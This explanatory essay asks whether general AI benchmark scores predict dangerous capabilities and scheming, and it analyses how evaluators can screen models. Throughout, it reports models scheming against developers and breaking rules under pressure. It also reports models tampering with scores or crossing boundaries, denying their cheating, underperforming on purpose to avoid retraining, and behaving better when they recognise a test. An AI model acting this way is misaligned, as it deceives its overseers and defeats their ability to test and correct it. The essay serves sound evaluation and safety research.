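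For a dangerous skill, an evaluator also needs to know how well a model could perform with the best tools a determined attacker might build, which is closer to maximum than to typical performance. Averaging more runs with a basic scaffold gives a more precise estimate of performance with that scaffold, but doesn't show how well the model could perform with better tools.

Two teams could estimate reliability better by building separate replication tests, each with its own tasks, scaffolds and limits, and running both on the same models. The correlation between their results would reflect errors that repeated runs leave out. It would still miss any weakness the teams shared, such as not knowing how to get the best performance out of a new model.

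## Can a general score forecast scheming?

A general score gives some idea of whether a model is skilled enough to scheme but is a poor guide to how often the model will do so. In one comparison of 22 models, general scores correlated .82 with tests of the skills that scheming requires and only .41 with tests of scheming itself. Willingness, which already complicated some of the replication results, is much of what evaluators want to measure in a scheming test.

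### Skill and willingness

In a typical scheming test, a model receives a task and discovers that its goal conflicts with its developers' plans, and evaluators record how often it deceives or works against the developers. The result could reflect the model's skill at scheming, how often it schemes when instructed to pursue a goal above all else, or how often it schemes without such an instruction.

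A simplified formula separates skill from willingness:

scheming rate = chance that the model can scheme × chance that it chooses to if it can

Here are three models with invented figures:

| General score | Can scheme | Chooses to, without urging | Rate without urging | Rate if urging raises willingness to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 2% | 1.8% | 81% |
| Medium | 60% | 30% | 18% | 54% |
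| Low | 10% | 60% | 6% | 9% |

The general score ranks the three models correctly when they are strongly urged, because all are willing and differ only in skill, but without that urging the most capable model schemes least.

Benchmarks test planning and reasoning, which a model needs in order to scheme. Its willingness to scheme probably depends more on how its developer trains it to behave, and two companies can train equally capable models to behave very differently. Similarly, general mental ability hardly predicts how much misconduct employees admit to at work.

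### Do more capable models scheme more often?

Apollo Research tests AI models for deception and sabotage. Its *More Capable Models Are Better At In-Context Scheming* (2025) compares newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, each with an older model from the same company. "In-context" means the model learns its goal, and what conflicts with it, during the test. In one setting, Apollo urged the model to achieve its goal and told it that nothing else mattered. In another, Apollo stated the goal without urging. In one of the tests, Apollo also tried giving the model no goal.

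More capable models schemed more on average, with and without urging. But results varied widely between tasks. In several cases, a more capable model schemed significantly more than the older one on some tasks and significantly less on others, so its average depends on which tasks the evaluators include. Apollo also judged that newer models schemed in more sophisticated ways, although the most extreme attempt it describes would probably have failed even in the test environment.

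Apollo no longer thinks that strong urging makes the test a measure of skill alone. It had originally hoped the urging would override a model's own inclinations. Any scheming shows that a model has the basic skill, but a model that schemes in 70% of runs may be no more skilled than one that schemes in 30%, because the difference could come entirely from willingness. Apollo considers only the test that gives the model no goal a clean measure of the model's own tendencies.

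The link with capability looks weaker in Apollo Research's later tests of individual models, which *A Science of Scheming* summarises. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lower on in-context scheming than o1, an earlier model. In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex had near-perfect scores on tests of its ability to sabotage AI research, above the human baselines. A month later, GPT-5.4 Thinking had low rates of covert deception and sabotage, comparable to those of GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.2. In July, Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

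OpenAI's models had therefore become very good at one form of sabotage without an obvious rise in how often they attempted it. This evidence comes from brief summaries of one company's models, and Apollo's tests changed over time, so it cannot establish a trend. But it does show that the 2025 finding was not a general rule.

### Two versions of Claude Opus 4

Anthropic allowed Apollo Research to publish results for an early version of Claude Opus 4 as well as the one it released. Apollo combined seven tests:

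| Setting | Tests on which the released version schemed less | Tests on which it schemed more | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong urging | 4 | 3 | No significant change |
| No urging, or no goal | 5 | 1 | About half |

In the second setting, the 95% intervals for the two versions did not overlap, and the released version showed no measurable scheming on four tests.

A correlation across models can't show why some scheme more than others. More capable models may also be newer, come from different companies and have different training, and any of these differences could affect the scheming rate. Comparing two versions of one model holds most of them constant. The two versions probably had similar general scores, though this isn't documented. If they did, those scores would have predicted similar scheming rates, but the rate fell by half between the versions.

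The results also fit the distinction between skill and willingness. If Anthropic had made the model less willing to scheme but no less skilled at it, scheming should drop a lot without urging and only a little with it. Safety training between the two versions is a plausible cause, but an uncertain one, because Apollo didn't know how Anthropic had trained either version. The released version still schemed more than any of the Claude Sonnet models, so the training, if that was the cause, didn't offset every other difference between them.

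There is more direct evidence that training affects scheming. In 2025 Apollo Research and OpenAI tested a training method designed to reduce scheming, which became significantly less frequent but did not disappear. The results were hard to interpret because the models were increasingly able to recognise the tests. The training may have made them less willing to scheme in general, or partly taught them to behave well when they noticed a test.

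Apollo also considered capability and willingness separately when it advised Anthropic on the early version of Opus 4. It judged that the model was not capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, but advised against deploying it because it deceived people so often. Apollo later wrote that it was still unsure whether this advice was too cautious. The advice would have been different if the model had the same general score but a low scheming rate.

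### A validation study of 22 models

In May 2024 Apollo Research wrote tests of two skills it thought a schemer would need, reasoning about oneself and keeping track of what other people know. In one test, the model had to plan a party without spoiling a surprise for the user. Apollo meant these precursor tests to give early warning of scheming, and it published tests of scheming itself that December. Apollo's *Our scheming precursor evals had limited predictive power* (2025) checks whether the precursor tests would have given that warning.

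Apollo ran the precursor tests and the scheming tests on 22 models, 100 times per test, and took the models' general scores from Artificial Analysis. In hiring terms, the general scores and precursor tests are predictors, and the scheming tests are the criterion. Although Apollo wrote the precursor tests first, this is closer to a concurrent study than a predictive one, because it compares results from a single set of models.

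| Outcome | Correlation with general score | Variance explained | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precursor tests | .82 | 67% | .60 to .92 |
| Scheming tests | .41 | 17% | −.01 to .71 |

The intervals treat the models as independent, so they are probably too narrow.

The correlation with scheming was just below the .42 or so needed for statistical significance with 22 models, but this doesn't mean that there was no relation. Narrowing the confidence interval to between .25 and .55 would take about 120 independent models.

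The sample does support the more limited conclusion that general scores predicted the precursor skills better than they predicted scheming. The intervals in the table overlap, but both correlations come from the same models, which allows a direct test of the gap between them. If the models were independent, a gap this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

Differences in models' willingness to scheme could explain the gap. Suppose general scores predict skill at scheming as well as they predict the precursor skills, and willingness is unrelated to general scores and adds to the effect of skill. Willingness would then have to account for about three quarters of the variance in scheming results to reduce the correlation from .82 to .41.

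Other explanations are possible. Many models scored zero on the hardest versions of the tests, which leaves less variation to predict. A different set of scheming tasks could also have given a different correlation. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to matter much, because the standard error of a rate from 100 runs is at most five percentage points.

The precursor tests were not reliable predictors either. Apollo had written easy, medium and hard versions of each test, with more hints in the easier ones. The easy versions helped somewhat to predict scheming, but the hard ones were useless or misleading. The hard versions often required one unusual insight that even very capable models missed, so a model could score zero and still scheme.

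Apollo also looked for warning thresholds, such as a score on the precursor tests below which no model would scheme in more than 10% of runs. It tried 100 pairs of precursor and scheming thresholds at each level of difficulty. Some pairs missed few models, but often only because the scheming threshold was so high that hardly any model could reach it. Apollo concluded that the precursor tests were not reliable enough for high-stakes decisions and recommended measuring the outcome directly where possible.

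These tests measured skills much closer to scheming than a general benchmark does. Their failure shows that a more specific test can still predict poorly, especially when it measures skill but the outcome depends heavily on willingness.

### Rule-breaking under pressure

One way to measure willingness separately from skill is to make the task easy. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) gave 12 models simulated tools that did the difficult work, so each model only had to choose which tool to use. The benchmark has 979 scenarios in cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation", which includes autonomous replication and acquiring resources.

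In each scenario, the model is given a task and two tools presented as able to complete it, one safe and one harmful. The instructions describe the damage the harmful tool would do and forbid its use. The safe tool always returns an error, and the model is told that it did not cause the error. The model then receives up to 12 messages that put increasing pressure on it to finish the task. Each scenario has six versions with different kinds of pressure, such as an approaching deadline, financial losses or the threat of replacement, which makes 5,874 tests in total. The score is the share of tests in which the model uses the harmful tool at any point.

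Here are the results for seven of the models and the average for all 12:

| Model | No pressure | Under pressure | Under pressure, with a harmless-sounding tool name |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2% | 10.5% | 40.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6% | 12.2% | 47.1% |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8% | 15.8% | 59.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | 46.1% | 61.4% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 57.8% | 75.2% | 80.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7% | 77.8% | 78.6% |
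| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1% | 79.0% | 84.3% |
| Average of 12 models | 18.6% | 46.9% | 64.2% |

Ignorance of the rules does not explain these rates. When asked, the models answered in over 99% of cases that they were not allowed to use the harmful tool. Giving the tool a harmless-sounding name raised the rate for every model, even though the instructions still described the damage the tool would do.

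General ability seemed to make little difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the strongest models in the study, and Qwen 3 8B, one of the smallest, had similar rates under pressure, while o3 had a far lower one. Sehwag and colleagues found a correlation of about .10 between the rates and the models' ratings on LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena). Its direction is unclear because they describe it as a correlation with safety in one place and with propensity in another. Either way, the rating explained only about 1% of the variance.

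Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general ability is "largely decoupled" from propensity, but 12 models are too few to support so strong a claim. The 95% interval for a correlation of .10 runs from −.50 to .64, so the true relation could be fairly strong in either direction.

A model's behaviour without pressure was a better guide to its behaviour under pressure, but not a very good one. In the published results, the two rates correlate .68. This is partly because the pressured rate also counts tests in which the model used the harmful tool before any pressure began. Without those tests, the correlation is about .39, with an interval from −.24 to .79. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash had almost the same rate without pressure, but under pressure Claude's rose to 12% and Gemini's to 78%.

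The scenarios measure willingness to break a rule, not scheming, because the model doesn't have to hide anything. They are also deliberately harsh, since the safe tool never works and the model can only finish by breaking the rule. Rule-breaking rates would probably be lower in tasks with a workable safe option.

### How often do current models cheat?

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the AI security company Gray Swan, measures how often models cheat on ordinary tasks. It counts cases in which a model tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. For example, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The tracker covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios.

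The table below lists some of these rates alongside the general scores that Artificial Analysis published in November 2026. The cheating rates for the two Claude models come from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

| Model | General score | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 | 4.1% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 | 0.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 4.1% |
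| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57 | 1.1% |

Both OpenAI models cheated less than both Anthropic models, although the two companies' models alternate when ranked by general score. Some of that gap may be chance, since the interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Some other models differ from these four by much more. The Gemini 4 models cheated in between 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) and 19.5% of runs, and one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a general score of 60, higher than Opus 5.5's.

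xAI's Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs. Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026) gives its predecessor a general score of 61 on an older version of the index, just below Claude Opus 5 at 63. According to Faisal, Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs. Unless Grok 4.7 is much weaker than Grok 4.6, two models with similar general scores differed more than threefold in how often they cheated.

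A model that cheats in plain view, or reports what it did, hasn't pursued a hidden goal, so cheating alone isn't scheming. It becomes more like scheming when the model conceals it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the five leading models AISI tested on cyber tasks would not admit to cheating when asked.

Cheating can also distort the comparison by raising scores on tests of skill. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on hacking tasks. They passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Cheating raised some models' pass rates as much as fivefold. If a general score includes passes like these, it partly measures willingness to cheat. It could then correlate with cheating even if skill and willingness to cheat were unrelated.

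A model's cheating rate also depends on its circumstances. When Kouremetis warned the models that cheating would mean automatic failure and listed forbidden actions, the overall rate fell from 33.0% to 8.5%, though four models cheated more. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models, in which agents copied one another. Agents that rarely cheated when alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. On a new problem, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had not.

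A model's general score is the same in all of these situations, so the score cannot predict how the model's behaviour will differ between them. It might still predict which models cheat more on average, but evaluators would need to take that average over the situations in which people use the models.

### When a model recognises the test

Evaluators learn little about a model's ordinary behaviour from a scheming test if the model recognises the test and behaves differently. In 2025 Apollo Research had to make its scenarios more realistic because newer models noticed implausible details, such as dates that made no sense. In a quick check of the models' written reasoning, Apollo found that they identified the test and acted on that knowledge in less than 1% of cases. The check didn't cover OpenAI's reasoning models, whose full reasoning was not public, and a model may recognise a test without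 writing that down.

Models seem to have recognised tests more often since then. Apollo Research found that GPT-5 regularly reasoned about the purpose of its tests and that Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed strong signs of recognising them. In May 2026 Meta's Muse Spark had the highest rate of recognition Apollo had seen.

If stronger models recognise tests more often, scheming rates can appear to fall with general ability when they are really rising. Suppose that a model never schemes when it recognises a test:

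| General score | Scheming rate when the model does not recognise the test | Runs in which it recognises the test | Measured scheming rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 0% | 10% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% | 10.5% |
| High | 20% | 60% | 8% |

The strongest of these invented models schemes twice as often as the weakest when neither notices a test, but it has the lowest measured rate of scheming. As with an inadequate scaffold, neither more runs nor a correction for criterion unreliability would remove this error. Recognizing a test could also raise the measured rate, for example if a model treats an unrealistic scenario as a game and plays the villain.

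Evidence on how much recognising a test affects models' behaviour is limited. *Scheming evals mislead in both directions* reports that models acted about the same whether they believed they were in a test or in real use, and mentions a paper from DeepMind and LASR with the same result. But the methods for detecting what the models believed were unreliable, which would make a real difference look smaller. For example, models might scheme in 20% of runs when they don't recognise a test and 5% when they do, with equal numbers of each kind of run. If the detector misclassified 40% of each kind, the measured rates would be 14% and 11%, a difference a small study could easily miss.

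A model may also deliberately underperform on a test. When Apollo tested models without giving them a goal, several underperformed to prevent their developers from removing some of their knowledge. Apollo later found evidence of deliberate underperformance in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Such behavior could make a dangerous capability look weaker than it is, so an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model's general score had overpredicted it.

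If a model underperforms on both the general benchmarks and the dangerous-capability test, the mistake is harder to notice. Its low general score would seem to predict its low dangerous-capability result, although both understate what the model can do. If several models did this, their underperformance could make the correlation between the two tests look high.

### How this differs from faking by job applicants

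Applicants who fake an integrity test distort the predictor, but an employer can later compare the scores with what happens at work and may find that the test predicts badly. In AI evaluation, a model that recognises it is being tested can distort the criterion, which is the scheming test that evaluators use to check how well a general score predicts scheming. To check that test, they would have to compare its results with the model's behaviour in real use, where scheming is covert and may be rare.

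Job applicants want high scores, which are hard to fake on ability tests. Getting answers wrong on purpose is easy, though, and a model trying to avoid restrictions or retraining has a reason to do it. A high score achieved without cheating is still good evidence that a model has a skill, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks one.

Job applicants know they are being tested, but a model may recognise a test in some runs and not in others. People can perform at their maximum rather than their typical level when observed, and a model may similarly show its best behaviour when it recognises a test. To forecast scheming, evaluators need to know how the model typically behaves, including when it thinks nobody is checking.

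Training can make behaviour in tests an even less reliable guide to behaviour elsewhere. Apollo Research reported in July 2026 that visible misbehaviour was becoming less common in leading models, but that OpenAI's training had made its models more inclined to seek whatever they believed their grader would reward. Such a model could behave well in tests because it expects a reward, and less well when it expects none.

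Evaluators have an advantage over employers because they can run the same model thousands of times and change one detail at a time. If its behaviour changes when a scenario becomes more realistic or signs of monitoring disappear, they learn something no general score would reveal. If its behaviour stays the same, the model may be behaving consistently or may have recognised every version as a test.

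## When is a general score good enough to decide which models need dangerous-capability tests?

Thorough dangerous-capability tests take a lot of work. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes simulations in which novices attempt the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. Evaluators would like to save such tests for the models most likely to be dangerous, and a general score could help them choose. A high score is a good reason to test a model, but a low score is rarely enough to justify skipping the test.

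Evaluators can't use a validity coefficient alone to estimate how many dangerous models they would miss. They also need to know how common dangerous models are (the base rate) and where to set the cut-off, which depends on how serious each kind of error is.

### How employers turn a correlation into a decision

In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables to help employers judge whether a test was worth using. An employer looks up the validity coefficient, the share of applicants it will hire, and the share who would do well if it hired at random. The tables then give the share of its new employees who will do well. The figures here use the same method and assume that half of all applicants would do well:

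| Share of applicants hired | Do well, validity coefficient .3 | Do well, validity coefficient .5 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 71% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 67% |
| 90% | 52% | 54% |

A weak test helps a selective employer more than a strong test helps one that hires almost everybody. *Personnel selection* (Lievens, Sackett and Zhang, 2020) illustrates this with a formula in which the average gain in performance is the validity coefficient multiplied by the average standardized test score of the people hired. With a coefficient of .50, hiring the top 10% raises average performance by .88 standard deviations, but hiring the top 90% raises it by only .10.

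The tables describe only the people an employer hires. With a coefficient of .5 and jobs for 10% of applicants, the employer rejects 83% of the people who would have done well. Even a perfect test would reject 80% of them, because there are so few jobs. The employer can accept this loss because the people it hires are good. In a safety screen, the equivalent of a rejected good applicant is a dangerous model that nobody tests, so evaluators need to know how many of those there are.

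### A screening example

Suppose there are 1,000 models, and both their general scores and their levels of a dangerous skill follow a bell curve. The 23 models whose skill is at least two standard deviations above average count as dangerous. Evaluators run the full test on the 159 models whose general scores are at least one standard deviation above average.

Models with a skill level of *s* have general scores that average *rs*, where *r* is the correlation between score and skill, and vary around that average with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²). With a cut-off of *c*, the chance of missing such a model is:

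chance of a miss = Φ((*c* − *rs*) / √(1 − *r*²))

Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point. If the correlation is .8, models two standard deviations above average in skill have an average general score of 1.6, with a standard deviation of .6. The cut-off of 1 is one standard deviation below that average, so the screen misses Φ(−1), or 16%, of these models. It misses a smaller share of more skilled models, and 8% of dangerous models overall.

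| Correlation between score and skill | Dangerous models missed | Number missed out of 23 | Share of tested models that are dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| .9 | 1% | Fewer than 1 | 14% |
| .8 | 8% | About 2 | 13% |
| .5 | 42% | 9 or 10 | 8% |

The few correlations researchers have measured are not reassuring. General scores correlated .65 with making copies in the Shanghai AI Lab's test and .41 with scheming in Apollo Research's comparison. If those figures held here, the screen would miss about 25% of the dangerous models at .65 and about 51% at .41. Correlations also tend to be lower among models released close together, and evaluators usually have to choose between such models.

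The bell curve is an assumption, and it probably makes the screen look more reliable than it is. When a developer trains a small model for one dangerous skill, the model can have that skill despite a low general score, and the screen will miss it. Such exceptions may be more common than a bell curve implies.

When few models are dangerous, a poor screen can look safe. With a correlation of .5, only 1.1% of the untested models are dangerous, but even choosing which models to skip at random would give just 2.3%.

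The number of misses also depends on how much skill a model needs to be dangerous. If attackers find better tools, a model only one standard deviation above average in skill might be dangerous. There would then be 159 dangerous models instead of 23. With a correlation of .8 and the same cut-off, the screen would miss 38% of the dangerous models instead of 8%, because many of the newly dangerous ones have only slightly more skill than the minimum.

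### How low should the cut-off be?

Evaluators can miss fewer dangerous models by lowering the cut-off, at the cost of running more tests. The last three columns show the share of dangerous models missed:

| Cut-off, in standard deviations from the average | Models tested out of 1,000 | Correlation .9 | Correlation .8 | Correlation .5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 above | 159 | 1% | 8% | 42% |
| 0.5 above | 309 | Under 0.1% | 1.5% | 22% |
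| At the average | 500 | Under 0.1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 1 below | 841 | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 0.6% |

To miss no more than 1% of dangerous models, evaluators would have to test about 16% of all models if the correlation were .9, 34% if it were .8 and 80% if it were .5. At a correlation of .5, testing every model would require only a quarter more tests, so the screen would hardly be worth having.

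A test is worth running if the chance that the model is dangerous, multiplied by the harm of missing the danger, exceeds the cost of the test. If a test costs $100,000 and always finds the danger, and a missed danger costs $100 million, evaluators should test any model with more than a 0.1% chance of being dangerous. That would be 23% of models if the general score has a correlation of .9 with the dangerous capability, 43% if the correlation is .8, and 91% if it is .5. Nobody can estimate the harm from a rogue or misused model very precisely, but a higher estimate always lowers the chance of danger that justifies a test.

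### Should every model get a specific test?

Employers often select in stages, giving every applicant a cheap test and interviewing only those who pass. AI evaluators could similarly use a general score to decide which models get a dangerous-capability test. Alternatively, they could restrict every model with a high general score without testing it further, or run the dangerous-capability test on every model.

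The next table compares these options for the same 1,000 models, assuming the specific test detects 90% of dangerous models and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, whatever their general scores.

| Design | Specific tests | Missed, correlation .8 | Missed, correlation .5 | Harmless models restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General score only, cut-off 1 above average | 0 | 8% | 42% | About 140 |
| General score, cut-off 1 above average, then specific test | 159 | 17% | 48% | 7 |
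| General score, cut-off at the average, then specific test | 500 | 10% | 18% | 24 |
| Specific test for every model | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 49 |

Adding a second stage without changing the cut-off makes the system less safe, because the specific test wrongly clears some dangerous models that the general score had flagged. It does spare most of the harmless models from restrictions. With a correlation of .8, evaluators can lower the first cut-off to the average and do almost as well as if they tested every model, with half as many tests. With a correlation of .5, the same two-stage design misses nearly twice as many dangerous models as testing every model would.

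Sackett and colleagues note that some employers set a very low pass mark on ability tests to reduce differences in hiring rates between Black and White applicants, and so lose much of the tests' benefit. In a safety screen, however, a low pass mark makes the first stage acceptable.

Evaluators can also add a short test of the dangerous skill to the first stage and fully test any model that scores high on either measure. A short cyber benchmark might have picked out GLM 5.3, the model that attacked Firefox despite a middling general score. This rule flags more models than the general score alone, so it requires more testing, but a low general score can't cancel out a high cyber score, as it would if the two were averaged.

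### Planning for a weak correlation

Validity coefficients vary widely between workplaces, so Sackett and colleagues advise employers to look at the low end of the 80% range as well as the average. Structured interviews have a slightly higher average coefficient than biographical questionnaires scored from past data. But the low end is .18 for interviews and .26 for questionnaires, so a cautious employer might choose the questionnaire.

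AI evaluators have even more reason to be cautious. Suppose they test 20 models and find a correlation of .80 between general scores and a dangerous skill. Sampling error alone gives a 95% interval of .55 to .92. With the original cut-off, the screen could miss from less than 1% to 36% of dangerous models. To miss no more than 1%, an evaluator would have to test about 34% of models if the true correlation is .80, but about 75% if it is .55.

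Uncertainty about a validity coefficient shrinks slowly as the sample grows. Lievens and colleagues point out that even a hiring study of 100 people leaves an uncertainty of about .20 on either side of the coefficient. Meta-analyses reduce this uncertainty, partly by including unpublished studies. A 1993 meta-analysis of integrity tests found 695 validity coefficients, only 67 of them from the published literature. Most of the others came from test publishers that had worked with individual companies.

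A meta-analysis does not replace local validation, which means checking the test on an employer's own people and jobs. Sackett and colleagues still regard a local study as useful evidence, to be combined with the wider average. For AI evaluators, a local study would check how well a particular general score predicts a particular danger in current models. Even two versions of one index may need different cut-offs. Anthropic adapted Epoch AI's capabilities index for internal use, with about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, and its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones.

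Local validation also has to include models below the cut-off, because evaluators who test only high-scoring models will never find the dangerous ones that score low. They could test a random sample of low-scoring models, but this gives strong reassurance only if the sample is large. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of low-scoring models are dangerous, they would need to test about 300 of them and find none dangerous, which is more than the 240 models in Epoch's entire public index.

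### Compute thresholds and the EU's rules

Some laws already use a general predictor, the amount of computation used in training, to decide which models need more scrutiny. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic calculations. California's SB 53 sets its threshold for frontier models at 10²⁶. A developer can estimate the amount of computation before there is a model to test, and can't change it by coaching the model for a benchmark.

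In Pimpale and colleagues' forecasts, training compute predicted benchmark results less well than a general score did. Compute thresholds also become less protective as developers learn to get more ability from the same amount of computation. A researcher at the evaluation organisation METR, quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), thinks such efficiency gains are a very large part of the speed-up in AI research. The EU's law partly allows for errors in both directions, because a developer can argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk, and the European Commission can designate a model below it as posing such a risk.

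Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would limit compute differently, by restricting how much of it companies use to make AI more capable. Because the boundary between capabilities research and other work is fuzzy, they would rather count some harmless work as capabilities research than let real capabilities research escape the limit. Similarly, a safety screen with a low cut-off tests some harmless models in order to miss fewer dangerous ones.

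The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can sign voluntarily, has a rule closer to screening by benchmark. A developer can skip the independent outside evaluation that the code would otherwise require for a particular risk if the new model counts as "similarly safe or safer" for that risk compared with a reference model. To qualify, the new model must not score higher than the reference model on any relevant benchmark, apart from negligible differences. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the new model to cause harm, and know of no difference in its design, abilities, tendencies or safeguards that would increase the risk.

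This rule is stricter than a cut-off on a general score, because a low mathematics score can't make up for a high cyber score and the developer has to compare the new model with one it knows well. But models with the same benchmark results can still differ in a dangerous skill. If the benchmarks together correlate .8 with that skill, there is about a 28% chance that the new model is more than half a standard deviation better at it than a reference model with the same results. The rule's safety therefore depends on the choice of benchmarks and the reference model's margin of safety.

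Developers' safety policies depend on low results too. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that companies justify releasing models partly by showing that the risk is below some upper bound. A dangerous-capability test provides such a bound only if the model fails it, and fewer and fewer tests are hard enough for the best models to fail.

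A forecast can also be a reason to take precautions before any test shows a danger. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold in its safety policy for AI that speeds up AI research, based on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed in current models. If such a forecast is wrong, the company will have taken precautions too early, which is usually less harmful than skipping a test because of a wrong forecast.

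### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, and perplexity follows from the loss:

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. Lower is better.

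OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wants developers to use perplexity in shared safety standards. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) argues that most AI methods only harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict a very large body of data, so better prediction is the key to understanding progress. Developers would agree on common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until they had become better, by some concrete standard, at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour.

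Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, took up the idea in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to keep building more capable AI but limit how far it surpasses people, so that people stay in control. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports their two principles. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman call perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ" and argue that without shared rules, cautious companies would fall behind. They don't propose a first limit or say who would enforce it.

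One argument for perplexity is that it clearly showed a recent change. OpenAI published the loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast. But the sample was small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be a measurement artefact.

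### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published Anthropic's own loss curve in response. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomes shared limits and considers loss an excellent research tool, partly because it can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But he sees three drawbacks in using loss to set a limit.

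The first is that it ignores reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and write code by being rewarded for success. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives Kaplan's figures for four OpenAI models, with capability scores from Anthropic's internal index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
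| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of o3's gain over GPT-4o to reinforcement learning.

Kaplan chose these models to illustrate a problem, so the examples can't show how well loss predicts ability in general. But the longer record supports the objection. Don't Worry About the Vase observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart, so most of OpenAI's progress in that period came after pretraining. Loss has been falling quickly again since GPT-5.3, and it may predict differences between the newest models better than between those in the table.

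Kaplan also objects to a limit because of how developers would respond. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, a developer could adjust its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. A limit on pretraining would also push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce models that act against human intentions. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

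Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. A model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite. Outside auditors would notice that trick but might miss subtler ones. Larsen's group also worries that developers would keep discovering better training methods under the limit, then advance very quickly once it was lifted. They still support the proposal because it would slow development for a time and give developers a standard they could improve.

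The two companies disagree less than the exchange might suggest. Pachocki had acknowledged that perplexity leaves out advances made after pretraining and is hard to compare between companies, and had proposed other measurements too. Kaplan would keep loss as one measure and add measures of overall capability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also proposes tracking how well people oversee AI agents and how the company divides its computing power.

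Another weakness of perplexity for choosing which models to test is that it predicts general ability, which is itself only a predictor of dangerous skills. Suppose that perplexity (reversed, so that higher is better) correlates .8 with general ability, that general ability correlates .8 with a dangerous skill, and that perplexity has no other connection with the skill. Perplexity then correlates .8 × .8 = .64 with the skill. In the screening example, that lower correlation would raise the share of dangerous models missed from 8% to 26%. A developer could sensibly treat an unusually low perplexity as a reason to start testing early, before reinforcement learning is complete. But o3 and GPT-4o had almost the same loss, so an evaluator who had tested GPT-4o and relied on perplexity would have seen no reason to test o3.
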